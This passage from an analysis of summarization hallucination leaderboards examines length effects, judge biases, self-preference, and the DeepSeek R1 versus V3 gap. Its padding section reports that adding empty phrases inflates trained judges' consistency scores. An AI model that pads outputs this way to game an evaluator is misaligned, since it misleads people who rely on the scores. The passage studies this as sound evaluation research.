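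These results support treating errors as nearly independent, but only within one biography. GPT-4o may make many errors about obscure people and almost none about famous ones. If it gets 10% of claims wrong on a tenth of topics and makes no errors on the rest, the overall rate is still 1% of claims, but the share of responses with an error is 6.5% at 10 claims and 9.6% at 30. In that case, length matters much less than the simple formula suggests.

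Zhao and colleagues also found that the share of wrong claims rises with length. In biographies of about 100 words, 5.5% of claims were wrong, compared with 7.8% at 200 words and 9.5% at 500. For 140 other topics, the share rose from 1.9% to 3.1%. They attribute the rise to models using their most reliable knowledge first and then turning to less reliable details. The share of wrong claims rose more when GPT-4o kept writing about one topic than when it moved between several, which fits that explanation.

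The checking method could account for some of the increase. Later facts are often more obscure, and the method counts a fact as wrong if neither Wikipedia nor one Google search supports it. The checker agreed with human annotators on 89.3% of 786 facts, so its errors could account for a few points if they were concentrated among obscure facts. Zhao and colleagues measured factuality rather than factual consistency. A summarizer can take details from the article instead of relying on memory, so running out of reliable knowledge may matter less on a summary leaderboard.

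### Scoring claims or whole responses

Scoring each claim separately removes the first effect of length, at least when the error rate per claim is steady. It also prevents a judge's false alarms from accumulating. Take a judge that catches 80% of unsupported claims and wrongly flags 1% of supported ones, whatever the length of the response. If 1% of claims are unsupported, the results are as follows:

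| Claims per response | Responses with an error | Responses flagged | Claims that are wrong | Claims flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 16.5% | 1.0% | 1.8% |
| 30 | 26.0% | 41.8% | 1.0% | 1.8% |

The judge has the same error rates on every claim, but its error rates on whole responses depend on length. It passes 90.4% of fully consistent responses with 10 claims and 74.0% of those with 30, because each extra claim adds a chance of a false alarm. If newer models write longer responses, the judge is invariant across generations at the claim level but not at the response level. The true response-level hallucination rate rises by about 16 points from the first row to the second, while the published rate rises by about 25.

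This calculation applies to judges that check claims one by one. It may not apply to a classifier such as Vectara's HHEM, which gives a whole summary a single score. The classifier's errors might rise or fall with length, and finding out which requires human labels for summaries of different lengths.

Published figures from OpenAI show how much the choice of level matters. OpenAI measured errors in ChatGPT's responses to real users, with web browsing switched on:

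| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major incorrect claim | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |

o3 scores slightly better than GPT-4o when measured by claim but slightly worse when measured by response. It also makes about one more claim per response. Both score differences are small enough to be chance, but they show how two reasonable measures of the same text can rank two models differently.

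The step from GPT-4o to gpt-5-main is larger. Incorrect claims fell by about a quarter, while responses with a major error fell by 44%. The newer model's responses were also shorter, at about 6.5 claims instead of 7.8. If major errors were independent of one another, the shorter length alone would have lowered GPT-4o's response-level rate from 20.6% to about 17.5%, accounting for a third of the improvement. The rest must come from other causes, such as fewer errors per claim or a smaller share of serious ones.

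OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports that the model's individual claims were 33% less likely to be false than GPT-5.2's, but its full responses were only 18% less likely to contain any error. OpenAI used prompts on which users had reported factual errors, so error rates were probably high, and the share of responses with an error changes slowly when most responses contain one. If the older model made 10 claims per response and got 10% of them wrong, about 65% of its responses would contain an error. Reducing errors per claim by a third would lower that to 50%, a fall of only 23%. If the newer model also made 11 claims per response instead of 10, the fall would be 18%.

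A model can lower its claim-level error rate without removing any errors, by adding correct statements. A summary with one false claim among five has an error rate of 20%. Adding five correct claims copied from the article lowers the rate to 10%. Splitting the correct sentences into more claims has the same effect, so the rate also depends on how the evaluator divides the text.

The response-level rate is more useful to someone who needs a contract summary without any errors, and the claim-level rate to someone who checks single statements. A leaderboard that compares generations would do best to publish both, along with the average number of claims per response, so readers can see how much of a change in either rate might come from a change in length.

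### Length as a shortcut for detectors

Length can also predict hallucination. In *The Illusion of Progress*, Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B answer short factual questions. They compared several elaborate hallucination detectors with simple measures of answer length. The detectors use signs of uncertainty in the model that wrote the answer. One of them, semantic entropy, samples several answers to the same question and measures how much their meanings differ.

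For Mistral, the average length of ten sampled answers reached an AUROC of 0.713, where 0.5 is guessing. Semantic entropy did slightly better, at 0.732, but the other four detectors scored between 0.635 and 0.697. For Llama, the best length measure was how much the ten lengths varied, which scored 0.751, against 0.678 to 0.784 for the detectors. Some detectors seem to have measured length indirectly. Eigenscore, which measures inconsistency in a model's internal states, correlated with answer length at 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral.

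Wrong answers may really have been longer, because a model tends to elaborate when it lacks the answer. But GPT-4o mini judged which answers were wrong. If it was more likely to mark long answers wrong regardless of their accuracy, length would predict its labels even if wrong answers were no longer than correct ones.

*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence on that point. Four people labelled each of 450 answers, so the researchers could compare scores for long and short answers that people considered equally correct. ROUGE-L, an older measure of word overlap with a reference answer, strongly favoured short answers. AlignScore, a trained classifier, showed no dependence on length, and language-model judges in general had the least length bias of the methods tested. When a language model supplied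 the labels, answer length performed worst of all the detectors the researchers compared.

The two studies partly disagree about how useful length is. Santilli and colleagues used the length of a single answer. In Janiak and colleagues' experiment, that measure was the weakest detector for Llama but worked fairly well for Mistral. The human-labelled results are more informative about judge bias, and they are reassuring. But they concern short answers compared with a reference answer, and a judge that handles those well might still treat long summaries differently.

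Janiak and colleagues also showed how a bias in the labels can make a detector look better than it is. They repeated sentences in Mistral's answers without adding information. With labels from ROUGE-L, the measured AUROC on one set of questions rose from 0.852 to 0.964 after four repetitions.

A detector that uses length as a shortcut can do well on one model generation and fail on the next. Suppose it flags every answer over 40 words. An older model hallucinates in 10% of its answers, and 70% of its hallucinated answers exceed the limit, compared with 30% of its correct ones. The detector flags 34% of all its answers. A newer model hallucinates at the same rate but writes more, so 95% of its hallucinated answers and 80% of its correct ones exceed the limit. The detector now flags 81.5%. Real judges rely on length far less than this, but any cue that was informative only for older text can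 shift scores in the same way on a smaller scale.

### Wording that moves the score

The most direct evidence of such shortcuts in factual-consistency verdicts comes from *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (Ramprasad and Wallace, 2024). It tested six judges: QuestEval, SummaC-Conv, the trained models UniEval and AlignScore, a small version of MiniCheck, and ChatGPT-DA, which was GPT-4o mini prompted to give a consistency score.

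Their first experiment used a small neural network that never examined the meaning of a summary in detail. It received only surface features:

- the share of word pairs and of names that the summary has in common with the source
- the similarity of its sentences to those in the source
- the share of words and sentences that are new
- the length of the source relative to the summary

Ramprasad and Wallace trained this network to predict human labels and then used it to sort other summaries by difficulty. A summary was easy if the network classified it correctly with high confidence, hard if the network was confidently wrong, and medium otherwise. All six judges did best on the easy summaries and much worse on the hard ones. On the medium summaries, QuestEval and SummaC-Conv dropped sharply, while the trained models and ChatGPT-DA dropped less.

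The drop on hard summaries exaggerates the problem somewhat. Ramprasad and Wallace selected these cases because their surface features were misleading, so a judge that gives any weight to those features will do badly on them, even if the features are usually helpful. Summaries that people mislabelled will also tend to end up in the hard group. But the experiment is closely relevant to comparisons between generations, because the network learned mostly from summaries by older models and sorted mostly summaries by newer ones. Some cases may therefore be hard because a cue that worked for older models' summaries no longer works for newer ones.

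In the second experiment, Ramprasad and Wallace took summaries that people had labelled inconsistent and compared each with a version that people had corrected with as few changes as possible. They also had an OpenAI model rewrite the summaries in ways that should not affect consistency, such as by paraphrasing, shortening, reordering sentences, substituting synonyms or adding a negation that kept the meaning. A good judge should raise its score for the correction and leave it unchanged for the other edits.

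Only ChatGPT-DA did this reliably. QuestEval's scores hardly improved when the errors were fixed. MiniCheck and UniEval often gave lower scores to sentences with a harmless negation, such as one that changed "mistakenly believed" to "did not realize". Several judges' scores rose as much for an irrelevant sentence copied from the source as for a real correction. If a judge averages over sentences, this is the dilution described above, since the added sentence is supported. But the higher score is an error in a judge meant to assess whether the whole summary is consistent, because the original mistake is still there.

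In *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025) repeated the edit test on summaries of science fiction stories, court judgments and scientific papers, using six trained judges and no prompted ones. Scores again changed with wording, and the effect depended on the subject. BARTScore fell after almost every kind of edit to legal summaries but stayed fairly steady on the other subjects. AlignScore also fell sharply on legal text after paraphrasing or compression. A larger version of MiniCheck was among the steadiest judges, apart from some trouble with negation.

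Like the cut-offs in AggreFact, these results suggest that freer rephrasing can lower a consistency score. However, in both studies a language model made the supposedly harmless edits, and some of them may have introduced real mistakes. Ramprasad and Wallace checked only a sample of the edits, and Mujahid and colleagues checked theirs with another automatic model.

For the stories and court judgments, Mujahid and colleagues also found that most judges scored general sentences, which draw on many parts of a document, lower than specific ones. For the scientific papers, the reverse was often true. Without human labels, they could not tell whether the general sentences contained more errors. A newer model that condenses more might therefore lose points because it makes more mistakes or because the judge can't find the scattered evidence.

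### Padding a summary with empty phrases

Ramprasad and Wallace then tried to raise scores deliberately, using two pieces of text that contain no information about the source. The first was a short fragment, "the document discusses", built from the word pairs most typical of high-scoring summaries. The second was a full sentence asserting that the summary agrees with the document.

SummaC-Conv, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck scored these phrases alone more than 0.2 points higher than the real summaries, on scales from 0 to 1. Adding the phrases to the end of a summary raised its score by 0.1 to 0.15 on average, about as much as correcting its errors. In one extreme case, AlignScore gave 0.33 to a claim about the release date of the PlayStation 4 and 0.76 to the same claim followed by the assertion. With a threshold of 0.5, adding the assertion would have changed the label from hallucination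 to consistent.

Padding often raised scores by more than replacing weaker summarizers, such as BART and Llama 7B, with GPT-4 or Gemini did. A newer model would benefit even without deliberate padding if its normal style included more phrases like "the document discusses".

Padding barely changed ChatGPT-DA's scores, and changed them much less than it changed the trained judges' scores. This is a point in favour of prompted judges, but the experiment included only one. It also didn't include HHEM, so it doesn't show how much padding would change the scores on Vectara's leaderboard. HHEM is a trained classifier, like several of the judges whose scores padding distorted, and Vectara could run the same test on it in an afternoon.

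### What the judge already knows

The prompted judge had a different weakness. A factual-consistency judge should compare a summary only with its source, but a large language model can also draw on facts from its training data. Ramprasad and Wallace tested this with claims from Wikipedia and false variants of them. Each false claim came with an altered article that supported it, so the judge saw some true summaries that the article contradicted and some false ones that the article supported.

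ChatGPT-DA scored an unsupported summary above a supported one in 0.2% of cases when the source was accurate, and in 3.1% when the source contradicted the judge's prior knowledge. The average gap between its scores for supported and unsupported summaries also narrowed. The effect is modest, since most rankings were still right, but it directly affects consistency verdicts. It is also predictable, because the judge scores statements too high when they are true but unsupported and too low when they are supported but false.

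If newer models add more correct background to their summaries, a strict leaderboard's published rate may miss many of these additions. A judge that recognises "2016" as the year of the London mayoral election may pass it even though the article doesn't mention the year. With recent events, a judge can also flag claims that the article supports. If a newer model correctly reports that an office has changed hands, an older judge may rely on outdated information about who holds it and flag the summary.

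### Style in general preference judgments

Researchers have studied how style affects judges mostly by asking them which of two answers is better overall, and these results don't transfer directly to consistency verdicts. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) examined Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user requests. Judges rated pairs of answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict. Feuer and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in the overall verdicts these five ratings could explain.

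The judges' ratings on individual criteria did not fully explain their overall verdicts. The unexplained share of the variance averaged about 55%, ranging from 26.2% for GPT-4o mini and 44.6% for GPT-3.5-Turbo up to 90.5% for DeepSeek-R1-32B when it didn't reason first. Ratings on different criteria were also closely related, with correlations above 0.93 for most pairs. A judge that likes an answer's style may therefore rate it as more correct too, although the correlations could also arise because better models do better on every criterion.

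Unexplained variation is not all bias, since some of it is random and some may come from the instructions, which told the judges to consider how much each criterion matters for the subject. A judge that gave correctness more weight in mathematics than in poetry would be following those instructions, but Feuer and colleagues' equations used the same weights for every question. A hallucination judge has less room for such shifts in weighting because it applies a single criterion. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a judge follows its written rules. Averaging can also hide the problem. After Arena-Hard Auto converted the verdicts into ratings for whole models, the five criteria explained 99.8% of the variation.

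### Self-preference and how to measure it

A judge may also favour its own writing. The simplest test is to count how often a model picks its own answer over another model's, but a strong model may do so because its answers are better. Researchers therefore check the answers against an independent standard, such as the correct solution to a maths problem. If the judge still picks its own answer when it is the worse one, that suggests bias.

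Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, point out a flaw in this method. If a judge got a question wrong, it will probably also struggle to recognise the right answer, whoever wrote it. They added a control by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. The self-preference on a question is then

probability of choosing its own wrong answer − probability of choosing another model's wrong answer

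with the same competing answer in both cases. For example, Llama 3.3 70B gave its own wrong answers on the MMLU exam a probability of 65.4%. It gave other models' wrong answers 42.1%, so only the remaining 23.3 points count as self-preference.

Over 37,448 comparisons, the control removed 89.6% of the bias that the older method would have reported, and half of the results lost statistical significance. No bias remained on news summaries. GPT-4 chose its own inferior summaries of CNN articles 49.2% of the time, but other models' inferior summaries about 67% of the time. GPT-3.5-Turbo showed the same pattern on CNN articles, and both models showed it on BBC articles. Each of these summary results rests on 59 to 173 cases, and GPT-5 decided which summaries were inferior.

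Self-preference persisted in some cases. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, three small models favoured their own inferior answers by 9 to 12 points. Larger Qwen models also clearly preferred their own answers on several tasks. These comparisons are closer to judging hallucinations than votes on general helpfulness are, but the judges were choosing between two answers rather than deciding whether one was false.

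*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measures self-preference using pairs of answers rated about equally good. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 20 other models' answers to 100 general requests, and the researchers kept pairs whose average scores differed by no more than 0.25 on a ten-point scale. They counted how often a model chose its own answer regardless of which answer came first, then subtracted how often it chose a given answer regardless of order when both came from other models.

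Eight models favoured their own outputs, nine favoured those of other models and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own output in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 19.3%, against a baseline of 42.2%. More capable judges were not reliably fairer. Asking the judges to choose on five separate criteria before deciding reduced the bias by 31.5% on average.

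The baseline that Yang and colleagues use doesn't seem to remove general preferences for length or style, although they argue that it does. Suppose a judge prefers long answers and also writes them. The preference cancels out in pairs by other models, where the long answer is the designated one about half the time, but not in pairs that include the judge's own long answer. Yang and colleagues therefore probably measured a mixture of self-preference and these general preferences. That would also explain Claude's result without assuming that it marks answers down for being its own, since a judge can score down features that its own answers happen to have. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) likewise treats response style as one possible source of self-preference on open-ended tasks and tries to reduce the bias by changing that style.

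Evidence about factual-consistency verdicts is much more limited. In Selvam and Ghosh's experiment, Gemini 3.5 Flash caught planted errors most often in its own answers. That suggests it wasn't lenient towards itself, but the result covers only one model on one task.

None of these studies settles whether judges favour related models. That may matter more than whether they favour their own text, because a leaderboard's judge is usually older than the newest candidates and so will often score its successors. Roytburg and colleagues' control could hide such a preference, because their experiment included several Qwen and Llama models. If a Qwen judge favours all Qwen answers equally, a substitute answer from another Qwen model would cancel the effect.

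### How a constant bias can create a trend

A judge that is equally harsh on every response can still show which generation hallucinates less. But a bias in favour of certain features affects each generation's score according to how often those features appear in its responses.

Suppose a judge wrongly flags 3% of consistent summaries written in a style close to its own and 8% of those in other styles. It catches 80% of hallucinated summaries in either style, and both generations hallucinate in 10% of their summaries. The newer one just writes more like the judge:

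| Generation | Summaries close to the judge's style | False-alarm rate | Published rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 20% | 7% | 14.3% |
| Newer | 80% | 4% | 11.6% |

The published rate falls by 2.7 points, or nearly a fifth, although neither the judge nor the true hallucination rate has changed. The fall equals the share of consistent summaries (0.9) times the difference between the two false-alarm rates (5 points) times the change in the share of summaries in the favoured style (0.6). If the judge also missed more errors in that style, the fall would be larger.

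Newer models could drift towards a judge's style, and so score higher, because developers may train them on text from the same model that serves as judge or keep the versions it scores best. They could equally drift away from it and look worse, for instance if developers start to prefer shorter or plainer answers than the judge writes. If the judge marks down its own style, as some of Yang and colleagues' models seem to, both effects are reversed. Knowing which company made the judge therefore isn't enough to predict the direction of the bias in a trend.

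To measure how much style and length shift a judge's score, researchers could take older models' summaries that people had already labelled for errors and rewrite them in the style and length typical of newer models. People would check that the rewriting hadn't added or removed any errors, and the same judge would score both versions. Any average difference in score would come from style or length, because the facts would be the same.

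## Whether reasoning models' higher scores show more hallucination

DeepSeek's R1 is a reasoning model, while its predecessor V3 answers directly. In early 2025, Vectara's *DeepSeek-R1 hallucinates more than DeepSeek-V3* reported hallucination rates of 14.3% for R1 and 3.9% for V3. Both models summarized the same roughly 1,000 short articles, and the same version of HHEM scored the summaries, so a change of test or judge can't explain the gap.

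The Star's *AI is getting more powerful, but its hallucinations are getting worse* (2025), reprinted from The New York Times, cited the scores of R1 and OpenAI's o3 (6.8%) as evidence that reasoning systems make more errors. It also cited OpenAI's own tests, in which o3 had a hallucination rate of 33% on questions about public figures, more than twice that of the earlier o1. On more general questions, the rates were 44% for o1, 51% for o3 and 79% for the smaller o4-mini.

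OpenAI's tests measure how well a model recalls facts from memory, so they can't show whether it misrepresents an article. o1, o3 and o4-mini are all reasoning models, so reasoning alone can't explain the differences between them. An OpenAI spokesperson told the newspaper that hallucinations were not inherently more prevalent in reasoning models.

The article offered two possible causes. Developers now train models heavily by trial and error on mathematics and code, which may make them lose other skills, and mistakes may accumulate over a long chain of reasoning. If either is right, R1's summaries should contain more false statements. But R1's score could also have risen for other reasons.

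| Possible cause of R1's higher rate | What one would expect to find |
|---|---|
| More false content | People find more false statements in R1's summaries than in V3's |
| More true additions | People find more unsupported details in R1's summaries, but most of them are correct |
| Longer or differently formatted summaries | R1 writes more words, or the gap shrinks when someone removes its formatting |
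| Judge errors on an unfamiliar style | People find nothing unsupported in many of the R1 summaries that HHEM flagged |

Several of these could be at work together, so what matters is how much of the 10.4-point gap each one explains.

### Scores from other judges

Vectara also scored the summaries with pairs of prompted judges, following the FACTS Grounding method. It did the same for OpenAI's reasoning model o1 and non-reasoning model GPT-4o.

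| Judge | R1 | V3 | o1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM 2.1 | 14.3% | 3.9% | 2.4% | 1.5% |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.37% | 2.99% | 1.00% | 1.49% |
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.09% | 1.99% | 0.90% | 1.39% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.89% | 2.69% | 1.39% | 1.89% |

R1 has the higher rate in every row, but with the prompted judges the gap is only 1.1 to 1.4 points, or 11 to 14 summaries in 1,000. That is few enough to be chance if the two models' errors are independent. The three pairs also share judges, so they aren't three separate confirmations. For OpenAI's models, the prompted judges ranked the models in the opposite order from HHEM, but by only about five summaries.

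Vectara suggested HHEM may be better than the prompted judges at catching hallucinations, because they showed the same trend only where HHEM had found a large increase. That argument assumes the increase HHEM measured was real. A strict judge and a lenient one would produce the same pattern even if most of R1's extra content were true.

### Whether R1's flagged summaries were borderline

HHEM gave R1's summaries a median score of 0.91 and V3's 0.93, so the typical summary was about equally well supported. The means were further apart, at 0.82 and 0.92, and the standard deviations were 0.23 and 0.06. Vectara hypothesised that R1 wrote many more borderline summaries. If those summaries scored just below the 0.5 threshold, lowering it slightly would remove much of the gap in hallucination rates.

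R1's figures better fit a pattern in which most of the failed summaries scored well below the threshold. If the summaries that passed cluster around 0.9, the 14.3% that failed must average about 0.3 to produce a mean of 0.82 and a standard deviation of 0.23.

V3's published figures are inconsistent. If scores have a mean of 0.92 and a standard deviation of 0.06, at most 2.4% of them can be below 0.5, even allowing for rounding, but V3's published rate is 3.9%. Vectara may have calculated the rate from a different set of summaries than the mean and standard deviation. In any case, a low score doesn't show that an error is serious, because a classifier may score a harmless addition as low as an invented name.

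### What people found in the summaries

For Vectara's *Why does Deepseek-R1 hallucinate so much?*, five annotators read both models' summaries of 50 articles. Vectara chose the articles at random from those where HHEM flagged one model's summary and passed the other's. The annotators used FaithBench's label to separate benign hallucinations from the rest.

| Model | Consistent | Benign hallucination | Other hallucination |
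|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 4 | 33 | 13 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 31 | 7 | 12 |

R1 had 27 more hallucinated summaries than V3, and benign ones accounted for 26 of the 27. Of all R1's hallucinated summaries, 72% were benign. In one, R1 described *Weekly Idol* as a South Korean television show, which is true, but the article didn't mention the country. It also called the film *Rio* "animated" and named COVID-19 where an article had given only case numbers and dates. When an article reported that police had found plants in "an elaborate grow house", R1 wrote that the plants were cannabis, which some readers would consider a fair inference. Vectara called adding such details "overhelping".

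Vectara warned that its way of choosing articles may have inflated the benign share, but the choice was a good one for explaining the published gap. An article on which HHEM flagged both summaries, or neither, adds equally to both models' rates, so the entire 10.4-point gap comes from articles like those in the sample, where HHEM flagged only one summary. On the sampled articles, R1 had 13 summaries with more serious hallucinations and V3 had 12.

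With only 50 articles, the true difference in serious hallucinations on articles of this kind could be as large as 19 percentage points. But the two published rates imply that such articles made up only 10% to 18% of the collection, so even a 19-point difference would add only 2 to 3.5 points to R1's overall rate.

By the same labels, few of HHEM's flags were false alarms. HHEM flagged one summary in each pair, or 50 in all, while people labelled 65 of the 100 summaries as hallucinated. HHEM agreed with them on 88% of R1's summaries and 70% of V3's, which leaves 21 disagreements. Given these totals, 47 of the 50 flags must have been correct, with 3 false alarms and 18 misses. So an unfamiliar style did not lead HHEM to flag many fully consistent R1 summaries.

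At least 12 of the 18 misses were in V3's summaries, so V3's true rate under the strict definition was probably well above 3.9%. If the sample is typical, the gap on these articles is 6 to 10 points by the human labels, compared with 10.4 by HHEM. R1 did depart from its sources more often than V3, but mostly with correct details.

The labels also weaken the evidence from the prompted judges. One judge that used the FACTS prompt agreed with people on only 17% of R1's summaries, compared with the 8% expected from a judge that passed all 50. It caught at most about nine of the 46 hallucinated summaries, so it missed at least four of the 13 serious ones and most of the benign ones. The small gap that the FACTS-style judges reported may therefore reflect low sensitivity as much as tolerance of true additions. A version that checked each sentence agreed with people much more often on R1's summaries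 (78%) but slightly less often on V3's (62%).

Vectara presented these results as a reason to prefer HHEM to prompted judges. The company sells access to HHEM, so it has an interest in that conclusion and in the wider message that new models need checking. The comparison also favoured HHEM because its verdicts determined which articles the annotators received. If HHEM missed hallucinations in both models' summaries of an article, that article was left out of the test. The finding about benign additions is more credible because it made Vectara's own headline figure less alarming.

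### Length, format and reasoning models with low rates

R1's summaries were shorter than V3's, so length can't explain its higher rate. An edition of Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* (2023) from 29 April 2025 gives average lengths, and includes five reasoning models with close non-reasoning counterparts:

| Without reasoning | Rate | Words | With reasoning | Rate | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
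| DeepSeek V3 | 3.9% | 88.2 | DeepSeek R1 | 14.3% | 77.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 3.0% | 67.9 | QwQ-32B-Preview | 16.1% | 201.5 |
| GPT-4o | 1.5% | 77.8 | o1 | 2.4% | 73.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Exp | 1.3% | 60.0 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking Exp | 1.8% | 73.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.4% | 97.8 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 4.5% | 99.9 |

If errors were independent and equally common per word, R1's shorter summaries would have a hallucination rate of 3.4%, slightly below V3's. Length matters much more for QwQ-32B-Preview, an experimental model from the makers of Qwen. Its summaries were three times as long as Qwen2.5-32B's. Under the same assumptions, that difference alone would raise the rate from 3.0% to 8.6%, which is more than two-fifths of the increase to QwQ's actual rate of 16.1%.

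The reasoning model has the higher rate in all five pairs, which would happen one time in 32 if both models in each pair were equally likely to have the higher rate. But three of the differences are below one point. The cleanest comparison is Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its thinking mode, where the difference is 0.1 points, or about one summary in 1,000. The large increase in R1's rate therefore came from something that not every reasoning model shares.

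R1's formatting is harder to rule out. Its summary of the *Weekly Idol* article began with the word "Summary" between asterisks, which produce bold type, and had more asterisks around the programme's name. Such marks may affect a classifier's score. People confirmed nearly all of HHEM's flags in the sample, so the marks can't have caused many flags on consistent summaries, but they could have made R1's additions easier for HHEM to detect than V3's. Vectara could test this by removing the marks and scoring the summaries again.

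A model's rate can also jump without reasoning. DeepSeek's March 2025 update of V3 scored 8.0%, twice the rate of the original, with summaries about nine words shorter. But two reasoning models were among the five models with the lowest rates on the board. OpenAI's o3-mini, at its high effort setting, scored 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.1%, although Gemini declined to summarize about 5% of the articles. R1 and o3 were therefore not representative of the reasoning models Vectara had tested, and Vectara had published these figures a week before The Star's article appeared.

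R1 does comparatively well under Vectara's other judge, FaithJudge. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists R1's May 2025 version at 9.78%, compared with 11.94% for GPT-4.1 and 15.85% for GPT-4o. On the HHEM board in April, the original R1's rate was nine times GPT-4o's. The newer version of R1 may explain part of the reversal, or FaithJudge's other tasks may, which include answering questions. But FaithJudge may also count fewer of R1's additions as hallucinations, because the annotated examples that Tamber and colleagues gave it mark some additions as benign.

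### Visible and hidden reasoning

A reasoning model produces two texts, the reasoning and the final answer. Some companies show users the reasoning, while others show a summary of it or nothing. HHEM appears to have scored only R1's final summaries, because the scored texts averaged 77 words, too few to include much reasoning. QwQ-32B-Preview's averaged 201 words, so they may have included some of its reasoning, which would make its hallucination rate hard to compare with the others.

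Whether a judge scores the reasoning or only the summary matters because reasoning often contains material that the model later drops. While summarizing the London mayoral article, a model might include "2016" in its reasoning, then leave it out of the summary because its instructions were to use only the article. A judge that scored the reasoning would flag the year, although the reader of the summary would never see it. The judge could score reasoning only for models whose makers publish it, so two equally faithful models could receive different hallucination rates.

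Scoring only the final answer avoids this unfairness but leaves out the reasoning, which users may also read. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) tested small reasoning models on questions about supplied texts and found that unfaithful content was more pronounced in their reasoning than in their answers. Some answers were correct even though the reasoning contradicted the text or went beyond it. A company that displays the reasoning therefore needs a separate score for it. These results also show that errors in the reasoning don't always reach the final answer, although the theory of accumulating mistakes might suggest that they do.

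Vectara tested more directly whether R1's reasoning was at fault by adding R1's reasoning text to V3's prompt and having V3 write the summary. V3's hallucination rate, as measured by HHEM, was 3.3%, slightly below its usual 3.9%. If R1's reasoning had been full of errors that a summarizer tends to repeat, V3's rate should have risen. When Vectara instead told V3 to think step by step, the rate fell to 1.5%.

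The experiment suggests that the cause lay in how R1 wrote its final summaries. A model trained to be thorough might add useful background at that stage even if its reasoning was faithful to the article. The experiment doesn't show that R1's reasoning was sound, though, because V3 may have ignored errors in the text it received.

### Reasoning models since R1

Reasoning models continued to get high scores on the leaderboard that Vectara opened in late 2025, which uses longer and harder articles. Gemini 3 Pro scored 13.6%, and Vectara reported rates above 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, GPT-OSS-120B, Grok-4 and R1. The small Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had the lowest rate, 3.3%, and the 15 best models in Stanford HAI's 2026 report were all below 6%.

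These models differ from the leaders in size, age and maker as well as in reasoning. The published rates also do not separate true additions from false ones. For example, one of the technical manuals in the new collection uses the abbreviation POR. A model that expanded it to "power-on reset" would be right, but would break the leaderboard's rule against outside knowledge. Gemini 3 Pro's rate of 13.6% does not show how many of its additions were true.

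*A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (June 2026) offers a closer comparison. It covered 28 models and found that reasoning made summaries more complete and concise, but left faithfulness unchanged or slightly worse. The Thinking version of Qwen3-235B scored 93.9% for faithfulness, compared with 95.3% for the Instruct version, which answers without extended reasoning. The smaller Qwen3 models showed the same pattern. A loss of 1.4 points is worth knowing about, but it is much smaller than the R1 headline suggested.

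Whether reasoning appears to make summaries more or less faithful can also depend on the judge. *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization* (2025) compared summaries GPT-4.1 wrote with and without step-by-step reasoning, and scored both with two trained judges, SummaC and AlignScore. On seven of the eight collections of texts, one judge's average score rose with reasoning while the other's fell. For scientific papers, SummaC's score rose from 25.2 to 40.5 out of 100, but AlignScore's fell from 56.3 to 7.5. For how-to articles, SummaC's fell from 38.4 to 34.1, while AlignScore's rose from 40.7 to 94.2. Changes as large as AlignScore's probably reflect the form of the text more than its faithfulness.

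### A comparison that would decide

The best-supported explanation for most of the gap between R1's and V3's scores is that R1 adds more true information that isn't in the source articles. The evidence rules out length as the cause and suggests that false alarms by HHEM could explain little of the gap. It doesn't show whether R1 also made more false statements, because people read only the summaries of articles on which HHEM had given the two models different verdicts. On the other articles, which make up more than 80% of the collection, HHEM may have missed more false statements by one model than by the other.

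To find out, researchers could draw articles at random, without regard to any judge's verdict, and have both R1 and V3 summarize them. Annotators would see only the final summaries, without model names or formatting that might identify the model. They would check every unsupported detail against outside sources and label it true or false. If R1's rate of false content exceeded V3's by as much as the published rates suggest, about 120 articles would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A smaller gap, such as 4% against 2%, would require about 1,100 articles for the same chance.

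The same design would work for Gemini 3 Pro and the other reasoning models on the newer board, whose high rates are still unexplained. It would work best with models that can run with reasoning on or off, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet could, because the two sets of summaries from each model would differ in little else.

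## What happens to a trend when the judge or the test is replaced

R1 and V3 summarized the same articles, and the same version of HHEM scored both. Readers who follow a leaderboard for several years rarely get such a clean comparison, because its operators replace the judge and the test, usually for good reasons, such as a judge that misses too many errors or a test on which most models now do well. But the third premise, that the judge and the test did not change, is false when comparing scores from before and after a replacement.

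Vectara's leaderboard has had three main periods:

| Period | Judge | Articles | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| From November 2023 | HHEM-1.0 | About 1,000 short ones, mostly news | Original |
| From the second half of 2024 | HHEM-2.1 | The same | The same |
| From late 2025 | A commercial HHEM, version 2.3 by May 2026 | 7,731, of up to 32,000 tokens (about 24,000 words) | New |

### A new judge for old summaries

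HHEM-1.0 could process only 512 tokens, or a few hundred words. Vectara removed that limit with HHEM-2.0 in April 2024, but the leaderboard moved straight from version 1.0 to 2.1. The move came within a year of the first launch, according to Vectara's *Celebrating 2 Million Downloads of HHEM*.

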